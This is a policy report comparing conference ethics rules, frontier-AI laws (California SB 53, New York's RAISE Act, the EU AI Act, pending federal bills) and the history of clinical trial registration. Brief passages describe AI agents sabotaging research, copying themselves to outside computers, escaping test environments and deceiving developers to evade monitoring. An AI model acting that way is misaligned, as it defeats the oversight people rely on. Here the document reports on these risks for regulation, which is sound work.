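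Cranor and colleagues warn that, over time, careful researchers may publish less and look unproductive to a promotion committee. Sudden enforcement can also hurt researchers. When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, the change caught many authors off guard, and Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because of missing sections.

Hecht and colleagues concede that some papers will bear an unfair share of the burden while standards develop, but judge the benefits to be greater. A better answer is to narrow the rule. A venue could ask for detailed evidence only from developers of frontier models, give a year's notice, and let outside researchers write "we had no access to this information". That would remove much of the unfairness while still letting the venue refuse papers. Voluntary reporting also takes time and is unfair,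 because conscientious authors spend days on it and careless ones skip it.

### Whether a threat teaches authors to hide risks

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a hypothetical case in which a program committee receives a valuable paper with one section describing research that should not have been done. The committee could accept the paper if the authors delete that section. Readers would get the useful findings, but the authors would learn that they can do such research as long as they don't publish it. Companies with alarming test results could learn the same lesson.

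This is a serious problem for any rule that punishes authors for reporting alarming results. It matters much less if the venue refuses papers only for withholding information, because authors then lose nothing by reporting such results. Dropping all sanctions wouldn't make companies candid. Prunkl and colleagues point out that commercial employers already have reasons to play down risks, such as protecting sales and avoiding legal liability, and those remain whatever a conference does.

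Supporters of the educational approach also hope that habits will spread by example. In 2021, the ethics committee chairs at NAACL, a conference on language technology, hoped that reviewers would eventually consider societal impact as routinely as clarity. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. AI researchers applying for funding at Stanford have to say whether their project poses risks to society and how its design will reduce them, according to *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar and colleagues, 2022).

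That is some evidence that a conference can influence other institutions without punishing many authors. But the organisations that adopted the idea have more power over research than NeurIPS does, because they approve or fund projects before the work begins. The practice was weaker among NeurIPS authors. Liu and colleagues found that only about a third of papers included an impact statement once it became optional.

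### What open science could lose

Domingos complained more broadly that research depends on a free exchange of ideas and that activists were shutting it down. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethics of AI research, but found it hard to dispute Domingos's points about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

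For frontier AI, the bigger worry is probably that strict rules would block criticism. If an outside group found that a commercial model gives dangerous advice, a rule requiring a safety case would block the group's paper, because outsiders can hardly write one. The company's own account would stay on its website. Softer rules carry some of this risk too. ICML's legal category mentions "terms of use", so a reviewer could flag a test that broke the company's conditions for customers.

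A venue can publish contested work with a warning. In 2015, the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper by researchers who had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the committee debated the paper at length, then published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The warning came too late to protect the people whose browsers had contacted censored sites, and a warning doesn't help if the published details are themselves dangerous. Cranor and colleagues accept that some results should wait until someone has dealt with the problem they expose.

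### The problem of formulaic text

Many authors will write poor risk statements if doing so has no consequences. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the NeurIPS requirement to include a broader impact statement. Some valued being made to think about the impact of their work. But over 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that nobody had taken their statements into account, and one respondent expected statements to become "pro forma" as authors borrowed from previous years.

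Hecht and colleagues foresaw that some authors would submit boilerplate and argued that even this would be better than silence. That was easier to defend in 2018, when people had to write the boilerplate themselves. A language model can now produce a page on societal risk in seconds, so readers can learn almost nothing from the page about whether the authors considered the risks.

Threatening to reject papers that lack an ethics section will get authors to include one, but it won't ensure that they think carefully about the risks. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that over-regulation would lead authors to have language models write their ethics sections. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) similarly says that long checklists lead researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. It suggests giving authors an extra page and good examples, with the statement due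 a week early, at abstract registration. Prunkl and colleagues suggest prizes for good statements.

A more promising fix for frontier papers is to ask for facts instead of reflections. "We considered misuse carefully" is too vague to disprove, but a former employee or an outside tester could later contradict a statement like "We ran this hacking test on this version in March, and the model completed 12 of 40 tasks." The venue would then need some penalty for false or missing answers, which moves the educational view closer to what Vishwarupe and colleagues demand, evidence that someone can check.

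### What would show that reflection changes research

Better-written risk statements are poor evidence that the research has changed, because authors can improve the text without touching the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) instead looked for changes to the research itself. It compared papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, and that were then rejected or withdrawn, with their next public versions. A new discussion of limitations didn't count as a change to the research. The methods or procedures behind the concern had to change, for example by removing people's names from a dataset or adding a safety evaluation. The study found no such change in 83% of 446 cases.

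Even a change in method doesn't prove that the flag caused it, since projects change between submissions anyway. Nishi and colleagues also acknowledge that they would miss authors who dropped a project because of a flag, which could be the strongest effect. A fairer trial would take similar projects, require a random selection of their authors to answer questions about risk, and compare the results. Authors would need to get the questions while they could still change their plans, because most of the experiments are finished by a week before the deadline.

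For a frontier developer, the most convincing evidence would be dated records showing that a venue's question led the developer to add a dangerous-capability evaluation, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release. The evidence would be stronger if the developer kept taking such steps for models it never wrote up for that venue. Nishi and colleagues suggest asking the questions earlier, by requiring an ethics submission before authors may send in the full paper. Venues would turn away authors who skipped it, so even this attempt to make reflection effective relies on refusing papers.

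## The case for leaving safety conditions to governments

A journal or conference can question only people who want to publish. Supporters of a third view therefore want the law to set binding conditions. A government can require a company to test and report on its model even if the company publishes no papers, and can fine it for refusing.

People who make this case mostly argue against self-regulation by companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked US Senate leaders to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

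### Harm before publication

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, criticised the habit of concentrating safety tests just before release. That schedule suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has access to it.

Someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. An employee could misuse the model. An AI agent could pursue a goal nobody intended, sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, perhaps while still in training. A company can end the risk from public access by withdrawing the model, but someone could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

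METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. It still considers tests before release necessary. Conferences usually receive papers after all of these stages.

Peer review cannot stop a model that has already escaped, and by the summer of 2026 this was a real concern. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another member of Congress wanted a federal bill to include rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that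 hosts AI models.

METR's argument also counts against any law that waits for a model's release, so it matters what the existing laws require and when.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US law on frontier AI safety and followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

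A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators, protects its weights and manages the risks of internal use. It has to follow this framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

By the time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with the same information is enough. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful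 human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 partly addresses METR's concern about internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

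SB 53 covers theft less well. Stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company could have its best model stolen and have no duty under the law to report it straight away. But a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring does count even if nobody gets hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

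The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of the total. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's, with a few important differences.

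One argument for leaving safety conditions to governments is that they can require fast reporting. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after establishing that it occurred or having good reason to believe it did. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

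New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it lacks a current statement.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It also gives the regulator more power than California's law does. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. Providers must also test and secure their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

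A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, providers give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally before that model goes on the EU market. The report must explain why the provider considers the remaining risks acceptable, which makes it the closest thing in current regulation to a safety case. Under the code, providers also have five days to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

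Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main gap is models that stay inside a company, because the Act's duties apply to providers that put models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses.

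| | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act and code | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Anyone who submits a paper, from any country |
| Timing | Public report by release; regular summaries on internal use | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; model report normally before sale | After the research, and often after release |
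| Access to evidence | Summaries and incident reports | Documents on demand and direct testing | Whatever the authors supply |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal | Rejection, retraction or exclusion |

The two state laws are more like disclosure rules than licences. Neither lets officials inspect a laboratory, run their own tests or block a release because a model is too dangerous. A company that honestly reports a worrying result and keeps to its own framework has complied with both.

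### Federal proposals in December 2026

Several members of Congress want to go further, but as of early December 2026 none of the three main federal proposals had become law. According to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

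The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. Six representatives from both parties introduced the original version on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and the Republican who co-led the first version has not formally joined the new one. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to examine models.

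The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before external use and also before internal use, the stage METR was worried about. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

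An earlier group of bills had also stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

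For now, the federal government is relying on promises. Six companies signed a White House accord in September, which Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

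### What the laws leave out

The state laws cover few developers. Those few train the most capable models, but the laws still don't cover some dangerous work. A model trained only on biological data probably wouldn't count as general-purpose, even if it were very useful to someone designing a virus. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and it told a state department to recommend updated definitions every year. A venue could ask about such models in its next call for papers.

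Much of what companies must report also stays confidential. California and New York both exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. The public will get anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. In the EU, the full model report goes to the AI Office, and the code calls for companies to publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks.

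Some of this secrecy is justified, because an incident report could show attackers how to repeat the incident. But public reports can also contain too little detail for another researcher to check a result. SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and its outcome, which is much less than the evidence Vishwarupe and colleagues want from NeurIPS authors. A venue that adopted their plan would have less power than California but would demand better scientific evidence.

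Neither state requires preregistered evaluations. A published framework serves part of the same purpose, because the company commits to thresholds in a public, dated document. If it raises a threshold after a bad result, it has to publish and explain the change. But the framework doesn't have to specify the test questions or the analysis in advance, so the company could still report results selectively.

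Legislation is also slow and applies only within its jurisdiction. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after it passed, while NeurIPS can change its handbook every year. A conference could also apply the same condition to every developer that submits papers, including those that do no business in California or New York.

Venues might also influence the law, as medical journals did by requiring trial registration before the US Congress wrote a version of it into law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices". If the main conferences agreed on a format for reporting hacking evaluations, companies might have to explain how their frameworks took account of it. New York's office can add reporting requirements through regulation, so it could adopt the format without a new statute. So far this is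 only a possibility, and neither law mentions conference standards.

### Using legal filings in a submission rule

Venues could use these laws without setting up their own safety regime. When a company submits a paper about its own frontier model, the venue could require links to the company's published framework and the model's transparency report. SB 53 already requires the large developers it covers to publish both. An organiser could check in a few minutes that the links work and that the report covers the right model.

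To keep review anonymous, authors could enter the links in a part of the submission system that only the program chairs can see, and add them to the paper after acceptance. A company writing about an unreleased model may not have a transparency report yet, in which case it could supply the framework and state that no report is due. University researchers testing a company's model could cite that company's report, but a missing report should not block their paper.

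The rule would be more useful if someone also compared the paper with the filing. Suppose a company's system card reports that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, but its paper reports that the model solved 5. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a different version or a shorter time limit, and reviewers could ask the authors for it. Without the filing, reviewers might never learn of the other result.

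Having the company answer in writing has a second advantage. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the prohibition is not limited to documents they file with the state. It therefore seems to cover what a company tells a conference, including a false answer to a question about dangerous-capability evaluations. A large developer that gave such an answer could face a civil penalty as well as rejection. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company might not be penalized for an answer that was carelessly optimistic.

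New York's public list would not show whether a company's models are safe, because the disclosure statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Venues should also be cautious about relying on the frameworks, because companies choose their own thresholds. A venue that labelled a paper "legal filings supplied" would tell readers where to find the company's safety rules, but it should avoid any label that suggests it has approved them.

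A venue could ask developers outside these laws for an equivalent framework and report under the same headings. That would extend the disclosure requirements to companies that California cannot reach, but it would be harder to enforce, since the organisers would have to decide what counts as equivalent and no attorney general could sue over a false answer.

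## What trial registration achieved in medicine

Medical journals have two decades of experience with the kind of rule an AI venue would need for preregistered evaluations. Researchers have checked thousands of trials to see which complied with the ICMJE's registration rule and what happened to those that didn't.

### Why editors demanded registration

Suppose a drug company runs five trials of a medicine and publishes only the two that went well. Both papers may be accurate, but doctors who read them will overrate the drug. Researchers can also mislead readers within a single trial, by measuring ten outcomes and presenting the one that improved as the one they had planned to test.

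Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, showed how much harm selective reporting could do. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) recounts that evidence linked the drug to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the main trial paper left out findings on heart safety. The drug stayed on the market until 2004.

In September 2004, all 11 ICMJE journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published the same editorial, *Clinical Trial Registration*. The editors proposed that researchers enter every trial in a public registry at its start, so that anyone could find out that it existed. They conceded that journals contributed to trials going unpublished, because editors also preferred trials with clear, positive results. They expected sponsors to complain about bureaucracy and revealing their plans to competitors,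 but thought that greater public confidence in research would make up for this.

The rule works because a sponsor has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows whether the result will be worth publishing. A sponsor that wants the option of a paper in *The Lancet* has to register, and the public can still find the entry if the drug fails and nobody writes a paper. Journals can therefore get some trials disclosed even though they never receive a paper on them.

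### What the rule requires and how editors check it

The 2004 rule covered studies that assigned people to a treatment or comparison group to test whether a medical intervention affected their health. Researchers had to register any trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 by the day the first patient enrolled. This is called prospective registration, and registering later is called retrospective registration. Trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005. The editors later accepted that they had not explained this second deadline clearly, and in ICMJE's FAQ page, *Clinical Trials Registration*, they let researchers register those older trials at any time before submission.

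The ICMJE at first exempted early-stage trials that tested only for major side effects or for how the body processes a drug. It extended the registration rule to them from July 2008.

The registry had to be free to search, open to anyone with a trial to register and run by a non-profit body. It also needed some way of checking that entries were valid. In 2004 the editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine had set up in 2000.

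In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), the journal editors then required researchers to fill in 20 items drawn up at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. These included the treatment, the target number of participants and the primary outcome, the main result the trial is designed to measure. A proper entry for the primary outcome gives both a measure and a time, such as blood pressure at 12 months. Some drug companies had been entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. The editors promised to read the entries and to treat blank or meaningless ones as inadequate.

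The list now has 24 items. An editor who receives a paper on a trial today can open the trial's registry record and compare the date the researchers first submitted their entry with the date the first patient consented to enrol. ICMJE (2026) changed the wording from enrolment to consent in January. If the researchers registered after the consent date, the editor should normally refuse the paper. The editor also has to confirm that the ICMJE accepts the registry and that the entry contains useful information. Approval from an ethics committee doesn't count as registration.

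The current ICMJE policy, *Clinical Trials*, allows editors to make rare exceptions for trials registered late. The authors must then state in the paper when they registered the trial and why they were late, and the editor should publish the reasons for the exception.

Editors sometimes misjudge whether a trial was registered before enrolment began. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 287 submissions that the journal's editors had flagged as apparently lacking prospective registration, and confirmed the problem in 239. Manuscripts often gave incomplete registration details, and editors interpreted the dates differently. Some researchers also later change the start date in the registry so that a late registration looks prompt. Blanco and colleagues therefore took the enrolment date from the manuscript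 and other submission documents.

### The rush to register in 2005

ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 records on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73%. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) attributed most of the increase to a spike around the September deadline. Over the same period, the number of treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825, and the number registered by companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734.

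Others besides the journals were also pushing for registration. A 1997 US law already required sponsors to register certain drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions. Public anger over Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil had put pressure on drug companies, and on the day of the ICMJE's announcement their US trade association said it would open its own trial database that October, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004). The WHO was working on a common standard, and members of Congress had introduced bills to broaden the legal requirement.

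In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin credited the outcry over the two drugs with making the public see why registries mattered, but dated the "avalanche" of registrations to the ICMJE's announcement. Zarin worked for the library that ran the registry, and the registry's figures fit this account. Registrations spiked at the journals' deadline. The 1997 law did not cover trials outside the US system for testing new drugs, yet company registrations of these trials rose from 77 to 1,348. It is harder to say how the journals would have fared without the scandals, since sponsors might have resisted much more in 1999.

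Part of the surge was a backlog, because the September deadline applied to trials already under way. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) examined 152 randomised trials that ICMJE journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. Researchers registered 118 of them after recruitment had started. The transitional rule allowed this for older trials, but an entry made partway through a trial is weaker evidence of the original plan. Growth continued after the deadline. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported more than 40,000 registered trials by April 2007, with over 200 new ones a week.

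Many of the new entries were vague or incomplete. In May 2005, Merck had left out the name or serial number of the drug in 120 of its 132 drug-trial records. By October it had cut this to 1 of its 184 records, but GlaxoSmithKline still had 48 vague entries out of 232. Companies left the primary outcome field blank in 24% of the 2,670 treatment trials they registered over the summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, but Novartis for only 8 of 239.

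Even a completed primary outcome field could be nearly useless. Zarin and colleagues found that only 31% of 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies gave both a specific measure and a time. Some gave only a single word, such as "tolerability". The ICMJE required a meaningful outcome, but companies could leave the field empty in the registry. Ripple, Tse and Zarin (2005) explained in *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* that only the ICMJE or journal editors could decide whether an entry met their standards. An editor might not look at the entry until the paper arrived years later, when it was too late to fix the original plan.

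### How many trials complied

Laine and colleagues wrote in 2007 that trial registration had gone from the exception to the rule, but they were counting registry entries, which leaves out unregistered trials. Later researchers started from published trials and searched for their registrations.

Four studies of trial registration drew on different sets of journals. *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) examined the BMC series, open-access journals that accepted late registration. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015) covered five leading psychiatry journals that required prospective registration. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) covered ten journals run by US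 medical societies, all with registration policies. Trinquart and colleagues pooled 40 earlier studies covering 8,773 randomised trials from many kinds of journal. About 53% of those trials were registered at all, and 24 of the 40 studies also recorded when trials were registered.

| Study | Trials checked for timing | Prospectively registered | Days of grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriman and Patel | 108, published in 2013 | 31% (33 trials) | None |
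| Scott and colleagues | 181, published 2009–13 | 33% (60 trials), counting only those with clear outcomes | None |
| Gopal and colleagues | 486, published 2010–15 | 70% (340 trials) | 30 |
| Trinquart and colleagues | 5,529, from 24 studies | 20% (pooled estimate) | Varied |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Scott and colleagues set aside 37 trials with unclear primary outcomes and two in a registry they couldn't open. If all 39 had been registered on time, the share would be 55%. Grace periods explain less of the difference. Eleven of the late trials in Harriman and Patel's sample missed the deadline by no more than 30 days, and counting those as prompt would raise the total only from 33 to 44 out of 108. The median delay among trials registered late but before submission was 356 days, so slow paperwork alone doesn't explain most of these delays.

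Journal policy probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, since authors with a late registration had a good reason to choose a BMC journal. But journals with a policy didn't always enforce it. Of the ten society journals, *Blood* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* published no unregistered trials in Gopal and colleagues' sample, but 16 of the 37 trials in the *Annals of Neurology* were unregistered. According to earlier research that Gopal and colleagues cite, editors relaxed their own rules because they didn't want to punish sound research, misunderstood which trials the rules covered, or feared losing papers to rival journals.

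The 20% average from Trinquart and colleagues is a poor guide to current practice. It includes journals that never adopted the rule and some trials that began before it, and results in the main set of studies ranged from 4% to 90%. Trinquart and colleagues also estimated that prospective registration rose from 3% of trials published in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Blanco and colleagues cite later studies with rates of 58.6% in rheumatology and 69% for a set of Swiss trials. Those samples differ too much to form a trend line, but they suggest that compliance kept improving long after the 2005 rush to register.

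Companies often complied better than other researchers. Among registered trials in the society journals, 12% of those with industry funding were registered late, compared with 32% of the rest. Scott and colleagues found that 37% of trials funded by drug companies were registered prospectively and kept their primary outcomes unchanged, compared with 6% of those funded by other private bodies. A large company can have staff who register every trial, while a hospital doctor running one small study may never have heard of the rule. The legal duties on drug trials probably helped too.

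Harriman and Patel also set out the case against rejecting trials that were registered late. Patients took risks on the understanding that others would learn from the results, and rejecting the paper adds to the problem of unpublished research that registration is meant to solve. But accepting it weakens the incentive to register on time. They suggested that journals could publish such trials with a visible "retrospectively registered" label, and wanted universities and funders to do more of the enforcement, because they deal with researchers before the trial begins.

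### What happened to trials that The BMJ flagged

Blanco and colleagues studied what authors did after one of the strictest journals found that their trials did not meet its registration requirement. The journal's editors apply the ICMJE's deadline under BMJ's *Trial registration* policy. The study followed the 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 that lacked prospective registration in an accepted registry. It excluded later submissions because their authors might still have been looking for a journal.

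Researchers had registered 146 of the 176 trials late, with a median delay of 193 days. A quarter of the delays exceeded 538 days, and about a tenth were shorter than 20 days. Another 23 trials were unregistered, and seven were in a registry that the ICMJE did not accept.

By spring 2025, 155 of the 176 trials (88%) had appeared in a journal, a median of 12 months after submission to *The BMJ*. *The BMJ* itself published one, after its authors explained that an incorrect email address had stopped an earlier attempt to register. Of the 155 published trials, 138 were in journals with an impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and 96 were in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations.

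Only 24 of those 155 papers (15%) stated that registration had been late or otherwise deficient. Ten more gave both dates, from which readers could work it out, and 121 did neither. The disclosure rate was still higher than the 2.9% found in an earlier study of *BMJ* submissions.

A paper can disclose late registration in a few lines. *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* reports that the trial enrolled its first participant on 30 April 2024 and was registered on 15 May, after four people had enrolled. It attributes the late registration to administrative delays and states that the protocol had been fixed beforehand and that no outcome data were examined before registration.

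Many authors also gave *The BMJ* wrong information. From 2021 its submission form included an optional question asking whether the trial was prospectively registered. Among 110 retrospectively registered trials submitted in 2021–23, authors answered the question for 72 and wrongly said yes for 60, more than half of the 110.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors who wrongly said they had registered prospectively made honest mistakes. Some may have confused registration with ethics approval, thought their study didn't count as a trial, or relied on the looser deadline in US law. The question they were asked didn't define "prospectively" or list the accepted registries. Journals should instead ask for the registration date, the date the first participant enrolled, and a link to the registry entry, as Blanco and colleagues recommend, and have an editor compare the dates. An AI venue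 could ask when a company filed its test plan and when it first ran the test, instead of asking whether the test was "preregistered".

None of this gives the overall rate of compliance. Blanco and colleagues started with papers that editors had already flagged and added an equal number of properly registered trials for comparison, so half of their sample is compliant by design. They didn't check every trial submitted in those years, and editors may have missed some late registrations. The sample also leaves out any trials that were registered late and sent straight to another journal because the researchers knew about the rule. The study is much better evidence of what happens after editors spot a problem, at least at a prestigious general journal whose rejected papers are often good enough to publish elsewhere.

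The comparison with properly registered trials gives some idea of who breaks the rule. Trials with non-profit funding had about 80% lower odds of lacking prospective registration than those with no funding or no stated funding, after adjusting for other differences. Trials with more authors were also more likely to be registered prospectively. Many offenders therefore seem to have been small teams with little support, and a clear warning before the trial started might have helped them more than a rejection after it ended.

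The ICMJE cannot make other journals keep their promises to follow its recommendations. It used to publish a list of journals that said they followed them, but dropped the list in April 2025, explaining that many of those journals did not and that it could not verify their claims (ICMJE, 2025).

### Whether registration reduced selective reporting

Registration was meant to stop researchers from hiding trials and switching outcomes, so registering a trial on time is only a means to that end. The most direct test is to compare the primary outcome in the registry with the one in the published paper.

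Scott and colleagues compared papers with registry entries for the 60 psychiatry trials, out of 181, that had prospective registration and clear outcomes. In 17 the paper and the registry disagreed, most often because the authors had left out a registered outcome. The other 43 seemed to match, but in 17 of those the researchers had changed the registry entry after the trial began, in one case after submitting the paper. That left 26 trials, or 14% of the 181, with prospective registration and no sign of a change.

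Gopal and colleagues found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 26% of the 413 registered trials they could assess. In another 13%, the registered outcome was too vague to compare. Huić and colleagues examined 152 trials published during the registration rule's first years in ICMJE journals, which wrote the rule. The registered and published versions differed in the primary outcome for 59 trials and in the target number of participants for 118.

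A difference between the registered and published outcomes isn't always a sign of manipulation. Researchers may drop a measure because equipment fails, or add detail that the registry entry lacked. Of the 17 mismatches in psychiatry, Scott and colleagues judged that seven favoured a statistically significant result and five did not, and they couldn't classify the rest. Still, that makes at least seven papers out of 60 with a favourable change to the main outcome, which the journals' editors could have found by checking the registry.

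These studies cannot show whether outcome switching became less common after 2005, because most earlier trials left no public record to compare with the paper. Comparing prompt with late registrations cannot show whether prompt registration reduces switching either, because a researcher who registers late can look at the early data, register the outcome that looks best, and publish a paper that matches. Gopal and colleagues found that registered and published outcomes matched about equally often in both groups, but in 67 of the 99 late trials, the delay was long enough for the researchers to have seen some primary outcome data.

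Weak evidence suggests that registration improves the published record. In the society journals, 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable results, compared with 64% of registered ones. This could be because researchers found it easier to leave unfavourable results unpublished when they hadn't registered the trial. But unregistered trials also tended to be smaller and were less often randomised, which could explain some or all of the gap. Gopal and colleagues mention a larger study that found only a marginal link between registration and favourable results. Blanco and colleagues cite research associating prospective registration with a lower risk of bias, but careful researchers are probably more likely both to register on time and to run better trials.

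Registration has made selective reporting easier to detect. Scott and colleagues could find the altered outcomes because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry. Editors benefited less from those records because they often failed to check them. An AI conference that accepted a registration number without reading the plan would probably repeat this mistake.

### The 2007 US law

Congress expanded the legal duty two years after the journals' deadline. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register trials of drugs, biological products and devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It also requires many sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the trial. The ICMJE has never made posting results a condition of publication. A journal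 could hardly enforce such a condition against a company that has a failed drug and doesn't want to publish. The FDA, however, can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

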